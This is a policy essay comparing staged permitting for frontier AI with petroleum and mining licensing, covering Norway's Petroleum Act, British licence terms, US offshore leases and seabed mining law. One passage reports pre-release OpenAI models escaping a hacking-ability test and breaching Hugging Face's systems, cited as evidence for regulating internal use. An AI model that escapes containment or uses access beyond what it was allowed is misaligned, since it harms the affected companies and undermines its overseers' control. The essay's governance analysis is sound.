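# Staged permits for frontier AI on the model of oil and mining licensing

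## What is staged permitting, and why look to oil and mining?

Under staged permitting, each phase of a large project needs its own approval, and one approval does not promise the next. Oil and mining law largely works this way. A company may win the right to search for oil under the seabed, spend years drilling, and find oil, yet still need the government's approval to build a platform and pump it. Governments could regulate the most capable artificial intelligence models in the same way, so that training one would not entitle a company to release it or to build a stronger one.

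A gate is the point at which an authority decides whether a project may enter its next phase. Norway is the oil country that comes up most often in comparisons with AI. After an oil company discovers a field there, the main gate is approval of its development plan, which lets the company build and produce from the field. Because the gates are separate, a government can close one and leave another open. NewsInEnglish.no's *Pressure rises to phase out Norway's oil* reports that a state commission, which wanted Norway to plan its exit from oil and gas, recommended halting new exploration licences and limiting further production and new production plants.

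### How a frontier model is made

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. "General-purpose" means that the same model can draft a letter, write software and work through a chemistry problem. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than a hundred experts, divides the work into stages.

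After collecting and cleaning the data, the developer trains the model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model works through billions or trillions of examples, typically predicting the next fragment of text, and an algorithm adjusts its internal connections whenever a prediction is wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but isn't yet much use as an assistant. The second stage, post-training, shapes the model's behaviour and skills. Developers train it further on chosen examples, or reward good answers and penalise bad ones, and alternate this with testing until the model does what they want.

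Next the developer adds the surrounding software (a chat window, content filters, access to the web) and puts the system to use. The first users are usually the company's own staff, which is called internal deployment. "Deployment" alone means making the model available outside the company. The developer can do this through a website or programming interface that it controls and can switch off, or by publishing the model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) for anyone to download. Nobody can recall published weights, so a permit decision made after such a release can change very little.

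Scaling means raising a model's capability by adding computation, data or further training beyond a level that an authority has already approved. Developers can do this by building a larger successor or by improving an existing model. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer when they answer, and less from size alone. A developer can therefore scale an existing model without a new pretraining run that others might notice. The stages also overlap in practice, so anyone who wants to require approval between them has to decide where each one ends.

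### What a compute threshold measures

Many rules for frontier AI use a compute threshold to pick out the models they cover. A rule applies once training uses more than a set number of arithmetic operations, usually 10^25 or 10^26. Suppose a chip performs 10^15 operations a second. A hundred thousand of them perform 10^20 a second and reach 10^26 in a million seconds, or just under twelve days. If the chips do useful work only 40% of the time, the run takes about a month. The same run would cross a 10^25 threshold within three days.

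Computation is attractive as a measure because companies already track it. Cloud companies meter it by the chip-hour and bill for it, as Christoph (2026) points out in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, and a developer has to plan it before a run begins. Nobody can meter or plan dangerous capabilities this way. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), an early and detailed case for regulating frontier models, suggested a very large amount of computation as a first way to identify them because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly. It also proposed that the definition take in other features over time.

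Christoph concedes that "compute is not harm", and compute is becoming a worse proxy for it. California's main frontier AI law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), sets its training-compute threshold at 10^26 operations. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research group, expects better algorithms to soon produce models below that threshold that are more capable than today's frontier models, according to recommendations that accompany LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. A compute threshold is a decent way to decide which developers to inspect, but it poorly predicts what an inspector would find.

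### Why a check at release may come too late

Anderljung and colleagues gave several reasons why requiring a permit only at release, when the public first gets access to a model, might be inadequate. Thieves can steal a model, or an insider can leak it, before release. Developers often deploy models on a small scale first, to paid testers and their own staff, which blurs the line between development and deployment. And some models may never go on sale, because the company prefers to sell what they produce.

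Much of this was a forecast in 2023, but by 2026 internal use was routine. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), frontier companies run their most advanced models in-house for weeks or months before a possible release. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) describes how companies use these models partly for AI research, so a model that no outsider has seen may be helping to build the next one. Most legal duties still begin only at external release. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) adds that public scrutiny, which often pushes companies to fix a released product, can't have that effect on a model the public doesn't know exists.

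In July 2026 OpenAI said that its own pre-release models had caused a security breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*, 2026). The models had escaped from a test of their hacking abilities. According to LawAI, the model chiefly responsible was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release. A permit required only at release would not have covered that model. A compute threshold of 10^26 operations might not have covered it either, because public information doesn't establish whether its training exceeded that amount.

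It is less clear that a permit before training would have helped. The failure was in how a test was contained, and any sensible applicant would have promised good containment. The incident is stronger evidence for some control over internal use than for requiring a permit at any particular stage.

### Notifications, permits and licences

A duty to notify requires a company to tell the authority something, but the activity goes ahead regardless. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. In California, large developers must send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. LawAI notes that the Californian duty covers only the assessments a developer chooses to carry out, so a company that investigates less has less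 to report.

A permit is government permission for an activity that is otherwise forbidden. If the authority does nothing, a company that needs a permit has to wait, whereas one that only has to notify the authority can go ahead. Anderljung and colleagues made a related distinction between enforcement, which punishes a breach after the fact, and licensing, which is meant to prevent one. They thought licensing was warranted only for the highest-risk AI activities, and only where other approaches looked inadequate. They worried that rules written too early would entrench a poor understanding of the technology, that licensing could also burden safety research, that incumbents might gain at the expense of newcomers, and that a regulator with too little expertise would end up depending on the companies it oversees.

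An oil or mining licence grants not only permission but also rights over a resource in a defined area, which the holder can assert against competitors. In return, the holder usually accepts a work programme of surveys and wells that it must complete by set dates to keep the licence. Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* that oil concessions in the twentieth-century Middle East went further, giving foreign companies exclusive rights over land that challenged the host states' control of their own territory.

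Writers on AI often use the word "licence", but they almost never mean one that grants exclusive rights. In the version Lawfare has described, developers would register with a government body and follow set practices while training and deploying their models. This licence would be a permit with conditions and would not give them exclusive rights.

An oil permit covers a project, but it is less clear what an AI permit should cover. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that frontier AI law should cover large developers as entities, rather than particular models or their uses. If they are right, a scheme that issues approvals model by model regulates the wrong unit.

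### One approval or several

A single approval is hard to time well. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as a system in which a product must go through a minimum of experiments and the government's licensing decision depends at least partly on them. If the government decides before training, there is no model to experiment on. If it decides just before release, the evidence is much better, but the company has already spent the money, and its staff may have used the model for months, during which it could also have been stolen.

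Several gates let the authority examine different things at different times. Before training, it can examine the developer's security, its procedures for recording incidents, and its assessment of the risks of the planned run. Anderljung and colleagues suggest roughly these kinds of conditions for a development licence. After training, the authority can examine what the model does. At this stage, an applicant might submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Later, the authority can reconsider its decision based on how people use the model.

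Requiring permission to develop something is less common than requiring permission to sell it, but it has precedents. Most people in the United States who possess certain dangerous pathogens or toxins must register with the government, undergo security assessments and admit inspectors, even if they sell nothing. AI:FAR's *Frontier AI Regulation Blueprint* sets out a path from before training to the public domain, in which developers seek permission before starting on a high-risk model. The campaign group ControlAI proposes three tiers of licence, with a training licence required above 10^25 operations.

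Staged permitting achieves little unless the authority sometimes refuses a permit. If it approves every application, the process only notifies it of projects and delays them. Projects stop for many reasons, so it helps to distinguish refusals, quashings and withdrawals. In a refusal, the authority rejects the application. In a quashing, a court cancels an approval that the authority gave. In a withdrawal, the applicant gives up before any decision, which may be because of the permit process or only because the price of oil fell.

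### Where the comparison comes from

The more common models for AI permits are drugs, aviation and nuclear power. Carpenter and Ezell examine the drug model and find it a poor fit in several ways. Anderljung and colleagues cite aviation among other licensed industries. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) prefers the nuclear parallel because frontier training also needs scarce, expensive and visible equipment. Oil has long come up in discussions of AI, but mostly as a metaphor for wealth. Yew and colleagues trace the comparison of data with oil back to 2006, and ask whether countries that buy "sovereign AI" from foreign companies expose themselves to the kind of dependence that oil producers once experienced.

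The most deliberate borrowing comes from Norway. In June 1971, soon after the discovery of the large Ekofisk field, a parliamentary committee led by Rolf Hellem set out its thinking on oil in ten points. Gjerde's *The 10 oil commandments* gives the full list. The first point calls for national supervision and control of all operations on the Norwegian shelf. Others call for bringing the oil ashore in Norway, founding a state oil company and banning the routine burning-off of usable gas. The points won cross-party support and guided later legislation.

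A group of fifteen experts wrote the Ten AI Commandments for Langsikt, an independent Norwegian think tank, modelling them on Norway's ten oil commandments. *Can we still shape the future of AI?*, from the Association of Nordic Engineers, summarizes the ten, whose subjects include sharing the benefits of AI broadly, foreign policy, infrastructure, data, research and giving citizens a sense of purpose. None of them requires anyone to get approval before training or releasing a model. Langsikt's managing director, Eirik Mofoss, presents them as a long-term compass because detailed rules for AI may be out of date almost as soon as a parliament adopts them. That worry is reasonable, and it also counts against permit schemes, which need detailed rules somewhere.

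Other writers have drawn different lessons from the resource industries. Haraldsen (2026), in *Kan Oljefondet bygge Norges KI-fremtid?*, describes Norway's oil history as a series of choices about where in the production chain to capture value, and wants the national oil fund to invest in AI at home. An essay in Resources draws on American energy policy for lessons about catastrophic risk, local consent, public wealth funds and lost jobs. Christoph does propose permits, but models them on carbon trading. A regulator would cap the total computation for high-stakes training runs and sell rights to it, and a developer with weak safeguards would need more permits for the same run. With a multiplier of 2, for example, a run of 10^26 operations would need permits for 2 × 10^26. Weak safeguards would therefore make a run more expensive, but wouldn't block it as a gate could.

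The idea of staged AI permits modelled on oil and mining licences has no obvious founding text, so the case for it has to rest on how resource law works. Resource law is a reasonable place to look because a training run resembles an exploration well. The company pays first and learns afterwards what it has found, and resource regulators have long experience of deciding what happens next. The comparison is limited because oil stays where it is, whereas AI's promoters, as Yew and colleagues observe, say every country can "grow" it. A state can keep a company off a seabed it controls, but if it refuses a training run, the company may hold the run somewhere else.

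## How does petroleum licensing split one project into separate rights?

Norway's main oil statute is the Petroleum Act, published in English by the Norwegian Offshore Directorate, the government's technical adviser on oil, as *Act 29 November 1996 No. 72 relating to petroleum activities* (1996). Under the Act, the state owns all petroleum beneath the Norwegian seabed, and no company may look for it, produce it or pipe it ashore without the state's permission. The state grants companies the rights to do these things separately.

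The separate rights are easiest to see if we follow one project. Suppose an undiscovered oil field called Lantern lies under the Norwegian Sea, at about 65° north. Lantern is imaginary, but its finders will face real rules, fees and deadlines.

### Opening the area

No company can get a licence for Lantern until the Storting, Norway's parliament, has opened that part of the sea to the oil industry. The Ministry of Energy prepares the decision under the Norwegian Offshore Directorate's *Regulations to Act relating to petroleum activities* (1997). It first drafts a programme of questions to study and consults on it, usually for at least six weeks. It then assesses how several possible ways of developing the area for oil would affect jobs, other industries, wildlife, the seabed and the climate. The public normally has three months to comment on the assessment, and the ministry can order more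 studies in response. When the ministry sends its proposal to the Storting, it must report the comments and explain how much weight it gave them.

All of this evidence is about an area rather than Lantern itself. Nobody knows yet whether there is any oil, so the assessors must guess what companies might find and build. The evidence is thin, but no company has a claim there yet, so this is the stage at which politicians can most freely ask whether they want an oil industry in that sea at all.

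The vote allows the ministry to start issuing licences but gives no company any rights. The weakest licence is the survey licence, which lets a company map the rock with sound waves and do some shallow drilling. It costs 65,000 kroner a year and normally lasts three calendar years. Competitors can get survey licences for the same waters. Surveying gives the company no preference when the state later awards Lantern's area, and the company gets no refund if a competitor wins it.

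A company that applies today is usually relying on a Storting vote that opened the area before the company became interested in it. Nearly all the acreage that parliament has opened is now on offer in annual licensing rounds, according to the Directorate's *An APA overview* (2025).

### The production licence

Next the ministry invites applications for particular blocks. A block measures 15 minutes of latitude by 20 minutes of longitude, which is about 28 by 16 kilometres at Lantern's position. Companies normally have at least 90 days to apply.

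How the ministry picks the blocks depends on how well geologists know the area. In mature areas, it offers the available acreage once a year through "awards in predefined areas" (APA). In frontier areas, it has generally proceeded step by step. *The Petroleum Act and the licensing system*, an official guide from Norwegian Petroleum, explains that the government waits for results from wells in a few selected blocks before it offers more blocks in the same area. This controls the pace of exploration across a whole region, so even a company with a good application can't get the neighbouring block while the government is waiting for results from another company's well.

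The ministry judges a licence application on the applicant's technical competence, finances, geological evaluation and plan for exploration and production. It may count poor performance under an earlier licence against the applicant, and may reject an applicant on national security grounds if a state outside the European Economic Area, or that state's citizens, controls it. Companies seeking a licence also go through prequalification. Licences usually go to groups of companies. The ministry appoints or approves an operator, the company that runs the work from day to day, and the group can't change its operator without the ministry's approval.

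The King in Council, in practice the cabinet, makes the award and has no duty to accept any application. In the 2025 round, though, every company was offered something. The Directorate's *APA 2025* records that 20 companies applied, one then joined forces with another, and in January 2026 the government offered the resulting 19 companies shares in 57 licences. Some applications may still have failed, since a company can win one block and lose another. The outcome suggests that unqualified companies mostly drop out before this stage, and that the award largely decides who gets which block on what terms.

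Suppose a group of three companies wins the block above Lantern. They now have the exclusive right to survey the block, drill exploration wells and produce petroleum there, and they will own whatever they produce. The first article of the model licence on ResourceContracts, a public archive of such documents, sets out this exclusive right. Norwegians call the document a production licence from the first day, although the holders may not know whether there is any petroleum to produce.

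A petroleum licence alone does not let its holders do very much. They still need permission to drill, build a platform, start it up, produce at a given rate and, eventually, dispose of the equipment.

### Drill or drop

In Norway, a company gets a petroleum licence by promising to do work, and it also owes fees and later taxes. According to the guide to Norwegian oil law in The Legal 500, a directory of law firms, companies pay no signature bonus (an upfront cash payment for a licence) and don't negotiate the economic terms.

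The promise is the work programme, and it comes with deadlines. The licence runs for an initial period of up to ten years, which the government divides into phases. The Norwegian Offshore Directorate's *Offer with work obligations*, the list of awards from the 2024 round, shows nearly the same programme for licence after licence. A typical one lasts seven years:

- In the first two years, the companies study the geology, often with new or reprocessed seismic data. They must then commit to a well or drop the licence.
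- In the next two, they drill a wildcat well, meaning a first well into an untested prospect. They then decide whether the result justifies planning a development.
- Two years of conceptual studies follow, at the end of which they continue or drop.
- In the last year, they prepare a development plan, and either submit it or drop.

The terms vary by licence. Some companies get only one year to decide whether to drill a well, and a few licences in the 2024 round committed their holders to a well from the start. A frontier licence in another of the Directorate's lists gave its holders three years to decide and three more to drill, within an initial period of nine years.

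The companies make all four decisions. The state has set only the deadlines and the consequence of missing them. If the holders won't commit to the next phase in time, they lose the area, and the ministry doesn't have to show that the prospect is poor or that a company is lazy.

The holders of production licence 1205 faced a drill-or-drop deadline of 15 March 2026 and chose not to drill. Their prospect, Smil, had a mean estimated size of 27 million barrels of oil equivalent, and they put the chance of success at 14%, according to the Norwegian Offshore Directorate's *Relinquishment report PL 1205*. Multiplying the two gives about 3.8 million barrels, a very rough measure of the expected find from a well. If they had decided to drill, they would have faced further deadlines in 2028, 2030 and 2031.

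A project can end this way without any authority refusing permission. The state still benefits, because companies have to give their survey data to the Directorate, and another group can apply for the same area later, when the authorities know more about it. Companies may also relinquish part of an area and keep the rest. The ministry can exempt a holder from the required work, so the obligations aren't quite as strict as they look.

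### Permission to drill

Lantern's holders find their seismic data promising and decide to drill. They have an exclusive right to drill exploration wells, but they need at least three more permissions, from three bodies, before they can start.

The Offshore Directorate issues a drilling permit for each exploration well. The Directorate's *Regulations relating to resource management in the petroleum activities* (2017) require the company to apply at least two weeks before drilling begins. The Norwegian Environment Agency issues a permit, under the Pollution Control Act, that limits what the company may discharge. Havtil, the offshore safety regulator, must also consent to the drilling.

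Real wells go through the same sequence. Oil & Gas Journal's *Equinor granted consent to drill Norwegian Sea Arkenstone prospect* (2024) reports that Equinor got its drilling permit for the Arkenstone well in July 2024 and Havtil's consent in October. Between those dates, Equinor had the resource authority's permission but could not yet drill.

Havtil is careful about what its consent means. In Havtil's *When do operators require consent?*, the regulator describes it as a formal expression of confidence that the company can carry out the activity prudently and within the rules. It is not approval of the rig, the equipment, the procedures or anyone's qualifications. The company has to keep checking that the conditions behind the consent still hold, and has to fix things on its own initiative if they don't. (Whether that division of labour is wise is a question that offshore disasters have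 tested.)

Together, the three permissions let the companies drill the well. If they want a second exploration well to measure the size of the find, they need another drilling permit.

### The development plan

If the well finds oil, the companies have six months to send the Directorate a written evaluation of the deposit. If they decide not to produce from it, they must tell the ministry within two years of the last exploration well and explain why. They may also ask to produce a little oil to test how the reservoir behaves, but should normally stop before they submit a development plan.

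Holders who have completed their work programme and met the other conditions are entitled under the Petroleum Act to extend the licence, usually by up to 30 years, for the part of the area that the government specified when it made the award. The ministry has no general discretion to refuse an extension because it has changed its mind about oil.

The ministry does have discretion over the development. The holders must submit a plan for development and operation (PDO), which the ministry decides whether to approve. If the project is large or important, the ministry submits it to the Storting first, so parliament may consider Lantern twice, first as an unexplored area and later as a proposal for a specific platform at a stated price.

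The ministry has far better evidence at this stage. The plan has to describe the reservoir, the production schedule, the technical design, the management systems, the economics, the emergency arrangements and how the companies might dispose of the installation. The ministry can ask each company how it will pay for its share. The companies must also submit an impact assessment describing the alternatives they considered, the discharges to sea and air, and what they will do to limit the damage.

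The companies draft the programme for this assessment and send it out for comment, but the ministry settles the final version. The comment periods for the programme and the finished assessment should each be at least six weeks. The ministry then publishes its reasons for approving or rejecting the plan. It can exempt small fields from the impact assessment if they will produce no more than 4,000 barrels of oil and 500,000 cubic metres of gas a day and should have no significant effects otherwise. In special cases it can waive the requirement for a plan altogether.

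The holders must not start construction or take on substantial contractual obligations before approval, unless the ministry consents. This rule helps keep the approval stage meaningful, because without it a company could start building a platform and then seek approval when refusal would mean abandoning a half-built structure. Even with the rule, each early contract the ministry consents to makes a later refusal more awkward.

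If the companies intend to develop Lantern in several stages, the law requires their plan to cover the total development as far as possible. This makes it hard for them to propose a modest first platform and reveal three others once it is running. The ministry may approve only some of the stages. The companies also need approval for any significant departure from the plan, and the ministry can require a new plan.

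Approval gives the holders permission to build. It also lets them plan to use their exclusive right to produce, which they have held for perhaps seven years.

### Production and closure

Even with the platform in place, the companies need consent from both Havtil and the Ministry of Energy, or a body the ministry authorises, before they first use it. They need consent again after major modifications, or to keep using the platform beyond its design life.

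The ministry separately controls how much petroleum the companies produce. It approves a production schedule before or with the development plan. When the companies apply, it then sets the quantities they may produce, inject or vent for fixed periods. It bases these permits on the schedule in the plan unless new information or other circumstances justify a change. Companies also need approval to burn off more gas than safe operation requires. The cabinet can impose a different schedule on a field already producing if important public interests require it.

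Closing the project requires a further decision. The companies must submit a decommissioning plan with an impact assessment two to five years before the licence expires or they expect to stop using the platform for good, whichever comes first. The ministry then decides what happens to the equipment and sets a deadline. Its options are limited because international rules generally prohibit leaving disused installations in the sea.

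Petroleum rights are granted one at a time and eventually expire, but the duty to clean up outlasts the licence. If the ministry orders the clean-up after the licence expires, the former holders still have to carry it out. A company that sold its share years earlier can also have to pay towards removing the wells and equipment that existed at the time of the sale, if the buyer does not pay.

### How far does Norway really separate the rights?

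Petroleum licensing splits a project into fewer separate rights than the number of approvals suggests. Drilling, building and producing each need permission, but the licensee receives the exclusive right to produce in the original award, years before the development plan. The Legal 500 describes the production licence as giving exclusive rights to drill and, subject to approval of a development plan, to produce.

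Norway only partly separates the right to search from the right to produce. Under a full separation, the state would let one company search and, after a discovery, decide afresh who could produce, if anyone. When the Norwegian ministry considers Lantern's plan, it can ask for changes, postpone the development or say no, but it doesn't choose among companies. A refusal alone would leave the three companies holding an exclusive right to a field that neither they nor anyone else could use.

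The arrangement makes commercial sense, as a made-up example shows. Suppose an exploration well costs $50 million and has a 14% chance of finding oil, and a field would be worth $500 million after all later costs. The expected value is 0.14 × $500 million, or $70 million, so the well is worth drilling. If the finder has only a 50% chance of getting permission to produce, the expected value falls to $35 million and nobody drills. The company needs to believe that its chance of approval is at least 50/70, or about 71%. Companies consider later approvals before they explore, so a state that wants wells has to offer them a fairly good chance of being allowed to produce.

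The Norwegian state wants companies to drill for petroleum. Under the Petroleum Act, the aims of resource management include revenue, welfare, employment and industrial development, along with a better environment. Companies must extract as much of the petroleum in each deposit as is prudent and economically sound. The state also owns part of many projects through Petoro, a state company, which took a 20% share in most of the 2024 licences it joined. If the holders of a field delay developing it, the ministry can order them to prepare for production, and can revoke the licence if they don't submit a satisfactory plan.

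Norway's Ministry of Energy can both withhold approval and demand production. It uses approvals partly to stop bad projects and partly to get better and faster ones from companies that might otherwise leave oil in the ground, so not every approval should be counted as a restraint. The Offshore Directorate and Havtil both report to this ministry. The Environment Agency reports to a different one and has a simpler job in this respect.

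### Britain's expiring terms

British law gives a company even more rights at the start. The Oil and Gas Authority, then the petroleum regulator, described the system in guidance from around 2016, and some of the periods may have changed since. The system divides a project into stages but grants few of the rights in stages.

A standard offshore licence had three terms: four years mainly for exploration, four years for appraising a discovery and planning its development, and 18 years for production. The licence expired automatically at the end of each term unless the holder had made enough progress. To enter the second term, the holder had to complete its work programme and give up a minimum area, usually half. To enter the third, it needed an approved development plan and had to give up all the area outside the development.

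The holder had the right to produce from the start of the licence, not just in the third term. The Authority explained that the licence gave the same rights throughout, and that nothing in it could bar production in the first term if a company moved that fast. The conditions for entering a new term set only the minimum that a holder had to achieve. If British licensees had found Lantern in the first year and obtained all the other permissions in the second, the licence terms would not have delayed production.

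The Authority was worried about untouched acreage, and the licence terms put pressure on companies that did nothing with theirs. The rent on each square kilometre rose over time to encourage companies to hand back what they didn't want. In frontier waters, a company could take a large area on a longer licence but had to give up most of it. Under the six-year version, it gave up 75% after three years and half the remainder at the end of the first term. If it started with 800 square kilometres, it would have had 200 after three years and 100 after six.

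Britain also varied when a company had to show that it was qualified. Applicants for an ordinary offshore licence had to show technical and environmental competence and financial capacity before they got an offer. Under the "Promote" licence, designed for small and new companies, applicants could win the licence first, pay a tenth of the normal rent for two years, and use that time to find money and expertise. They could not operate until they had qualified, and the licence expired at the end of the second year unless they had both qualified and made a firm commitment to drill or do equally substantial work. This order seems sensible because an unqualified holder can do little damage with a right it cannot yet use, although it does keep others out for two years.

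*The Petroleum Licensing (Exploration and Production) (Landward Areas) Regulations 2014* (Department of Energy and Climate Change, 2014) sets out standard clauses for onshore licences, which grant an exclusive licence to "search and bore for, and get, Petroleum". If the licence has a drill-or-drop period, it expires automatically when that period ends, unless the holder has done the first part of its work programme and undertaken to do the rest. The minister may intervene to keep the licence in force.

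After the second term, a licence continued if the minister had approved the holder's programme. Without that approval, it still continued if the minister had imposed a programme or had directed that the licence continue in order to secure the maximum economic recovery of petroleum.

The licence alone did not authorise a whole project. An onshore holder also needed access to the land and planning permission from the local authority, and had to comply with health and safety rules. The Authority warned companies that they faced other controls unrelated to the Petroleum Act, and said it was impossible to summarise them all. A British company could hold a valid, exclusive right to produce oil and still lack permission to put a drilling rig in a farmer's field. This spreads the power to stop a project among several authorities.

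### The American lease

The clearest statement that a right to one phase of a project does not guarantee a right to the next comes from a US lawsuit about when a neighbour may object. Since Congress amended the offshore leasing statute in 1978, projects in federal waters have gone through four stages. The Department of the Interior prepares a five-year leasing programme, then holds sales at which companies buy leases on particular tracts of seabed. The companies then explore and, if they find oil or gas, move on to development and production. They need separate approval of their plans for each of these last two stages.

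In 1980 the US Interior Department was preparing Lease Sale 53, off California. The Coastal Zone Management Act required federal agencies to make any activity that directly affected a state's coastal zone consistent, as far as practicable, with the state's own coastal programme. On 8 July the California Coastal Commission told the department that the sale was such an activity and demanded that it show the sale was consistent. The department disagreed but removed 128 tracts in four northern basins from the sale, leaving 115 in the Santa Maria Basin, according to the statement of facts in the US Supreme Court's *Secretary of Interior v. California*. The dispute went to court, and the federal appeals court sided with California.

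The Supreme Court reversed that decision by five votes to four on 11 January 1984. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote for the majority in the US Supreme Court's *Secretary of the Interior v. California* (1984). The words "directly affecting" did not settle the case, and the agency that administered the coastal statute had changed its interpretation too often to guide the majority. The majority concluded from the legislative history that Congress had not meant lease sales to need this kind of review, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Secretary of the Interior v. California* (1984).

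The majority also relied on the limited rights that a lease gives. It thought another part of the coastal statute, covering private companies' activities under federal licences and permits, was more relevant to oil leasing. But a lease sale didn't trigger that part either, because the department was not approving any plan to explore, develop or produce. In the Supreme Court's summary of the ruling, Congress had "carefully codified the fine distinction" between selling a lease and issuing a permit for those activities. O'Connor wrote that a lease gave its buyer only priority in submitting plans for full exploration and production. If the government rejected the plans, the buyer could not go ahead. Any serious effect on the coast would have to come from a later stage, which had its own review.

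Even if one accepts all of this, it is easy to sympathise with California, because a coastal state has good reason to want a hearing before companies have paid for the tracts. By the time a development plan reaches officials, a company has spent a great deal to make a discovery, and many people are probably hoping for jobs. That makes the plan harder to reject, even if officials insist that a lease promises nothing. The majority's reasoning is legally tidy, but it is reassuring only if the people who review the later plans are willing to reject them.

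Congress changed the coastal statute in 1990 to overturn the result, so the case no longer shows whether lease sales need a consistency review. But the Court's description of the stages has remained useful. The US Department of Justice later quoted it in a brief, including the statement that review at each stage "may, but need not" end with the company gaining rights to do more. The government had described the process the same way when it argued the case. The Supreme Court's transcript shows Solicitor General Rex Lee beginning his argument by listing the four stages.

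In practice, the American lease is closer to a Norwegian production licence than this makes it sound. If the leaseholder has priority in submitting plans for a tract, its competitors can do little there while the lease lasts. In both countries, a company can shut out its rivals early but has to wait for permission to build. The Norwegian holder has a right to produce that it cannot yet exercise, while the American holder has only priority in submitting plans. This difference in wording may matter a good deal to whoever has to pay if the government refuses permission.

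### The three regimes side by side

For Lantern's finders, the three systems would compare as follows. The British column describes the offshore rules of about 2016.

| | Norway | United Kingdom | United States (federal waters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How a company gets an area | Parliament opens the area; the cabinet then awards a production licence, usually in a licensing round | The government grants a production licence on application | The company buys a lease at a sale held under a five-year programme |
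| What it holds at that point | Exclusive right to explore and produce, subject to later approvals | Exclusive right to explore and produce, unchanged from start to end | Priority in submitting plans, with no right yet to full exploration or production |
| What it needs before exploration drilling | Drilling permit, safety consent and discharge permit | The licence, plus compliance with separate controls | Approval at the exploration stage |
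| What it needs before building and producing | Approved development plan, consent to start up and production permits | Approved development plan, plus separate environmental and safety decisions | Approval at the development and production stage |
| What happens if it stops progressing | It must drop the licence at the next deadline in the work programme | The licence expires at the end of the term | It gains no right to the next stage |

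## What does an exploration right in mining entitle its holder to next?

A Norwegian oil company receives the right to produce before it has found anything, but needs further permission to use that right. Mining law usually grants the right to explore and the right to extract at different times. A company first gets an exploration licence, usually for a few years. If it finds a deposit worth mining, it applies for a second title, usually a mining lease, over the ground it wants to dig up. The lease gives it the right to extract and sell the minerals, often for twenty years or more. Before digging, it also needs operating approvals, typically an environmental permit, approval of the mine plan and a financial guarantee for cleaning up the site.

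A company that finds a deposit under an exploration right has spent its money but cannot mine the deposit until it gets a lease. Laws differ on whether it can demand one. Some give a discoverer who meets listed conditions a claim to the lease, while others let the state refuse.

### "Shall" and "may"

The US Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980 takes the first approach. It covers American companies that want to mine the ocean floor beyond any country's jurisdiction, and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) administers it. The head of NOAA "shall issue to applicants who are eligible therefor" both exploration licences and commercial recovery permits, which allow mining (Counsel Stack, *Licenses for exploration and permits for commercial recovery*).

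The Act also protects an explorer that is preparing its application, because nobody else can get a recovery permit for the area while the explorer's licence is valid (statute text on govinfo, the US government's document archive). The licence lasts ten years. According to vLex's *Duration of Licenses and Permits* (2023), NOAA must extend it on request if the holder has substantially complied with the licence and its exploration plan.

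The Australian state of New South Wales takes the second approach. Under its Mining Act 1992, the minister may grant or refuse an application for a mining lease. Even a company that has found a good deposit and done everything its exploration licence required has no right to a lease.

Investors prefer "shall" because a state with full discretion could refuse the lease or charge too much for it. Suppose a company spends $80 million on exploration and finds a deposit worth $200 million after all later costs. The state could demand $150 million for the lease. The company would probably pay, since $50 million is better than nothing, but it would have lost $30 million on the whole venture. A company that expects this won't explore. Small exploration firms also want a claim to the lease because many of them sell their discoveries to larger companies rather than build mines, and those companies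 pay less for a deposit they may not be allowed to mine. A claim also gives a company a stronger case in court or in investment arbitration if the state refuses.

Regulators prefer "may" because they know little when they grant the exploration licence. They learn only later exactly where the deposit is, what else is in the rock and whose water supply runs through it. Legislators can't list every good reason for refusal in advance.

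In practice the two approaches differ less than their wording implies, because the strength of a claim depends on the conditions attached to it. Lowrey (2026), writing for the Deep Sea Mining Campaign in *We told the US government to reject TMC's deep sea mining application*, points out that the 1980 Act forbids NOAA to issue a permit if the proposed mining would cause a "significant adverse effect" on the marine environment. Somebody has to decide what counts as significant, which gives an official who wants to refuse some room to do so. The main effect of the claim is that the official can't refuse just because the mine seems a bad idea, and has to show that the applicant fails a condition.

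### Exploration contracts without a mining code

The International Seabed Authority began granting exploration rights long before it had rules for mining. It controls mining on the seabed beyond national jurisdiction on behalf of more than 170 member states. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea treats that seabed and its minerals as the common heritage of humankind. The United States never ratified the convention and isn't a member of the Authority.

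Companies are mostly interested in polymetallic nodules, lumps of rock that lie on the seabed or half-buried in it and contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. The largest concentration of exploration contracts is in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, between Hawaii and Mexico. The Authority has issued 31 exploration contracts to 21 contractors, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026). It has not authorised any mining. The Research Institute for Sustainability's *How to Govern the Deep Ocean?* (2026) explains that the Authority has exploration rules for three kinds of deposit, but member states are still negotiating the rules for exploitation, the Authority's word for mining. Together the two sets make up the Mining Code.

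Under the convention, an explorer has preference and priority over other applicants to mine the same minerals in the same area, though it can lose this if it performs badly. The Legal and Technical Commission, a panel of elected experts, reviews the explorer's application before the Council, a body of 36 member states, decides on it. If the Commission recommends approval, the Council can reject the plan only by a two-thirds majority that includes a majority in each of its voting chambers. These rules come much closer to requiring approval than to merely allowing it, even though the Authority hasn't finished writing the conditions.

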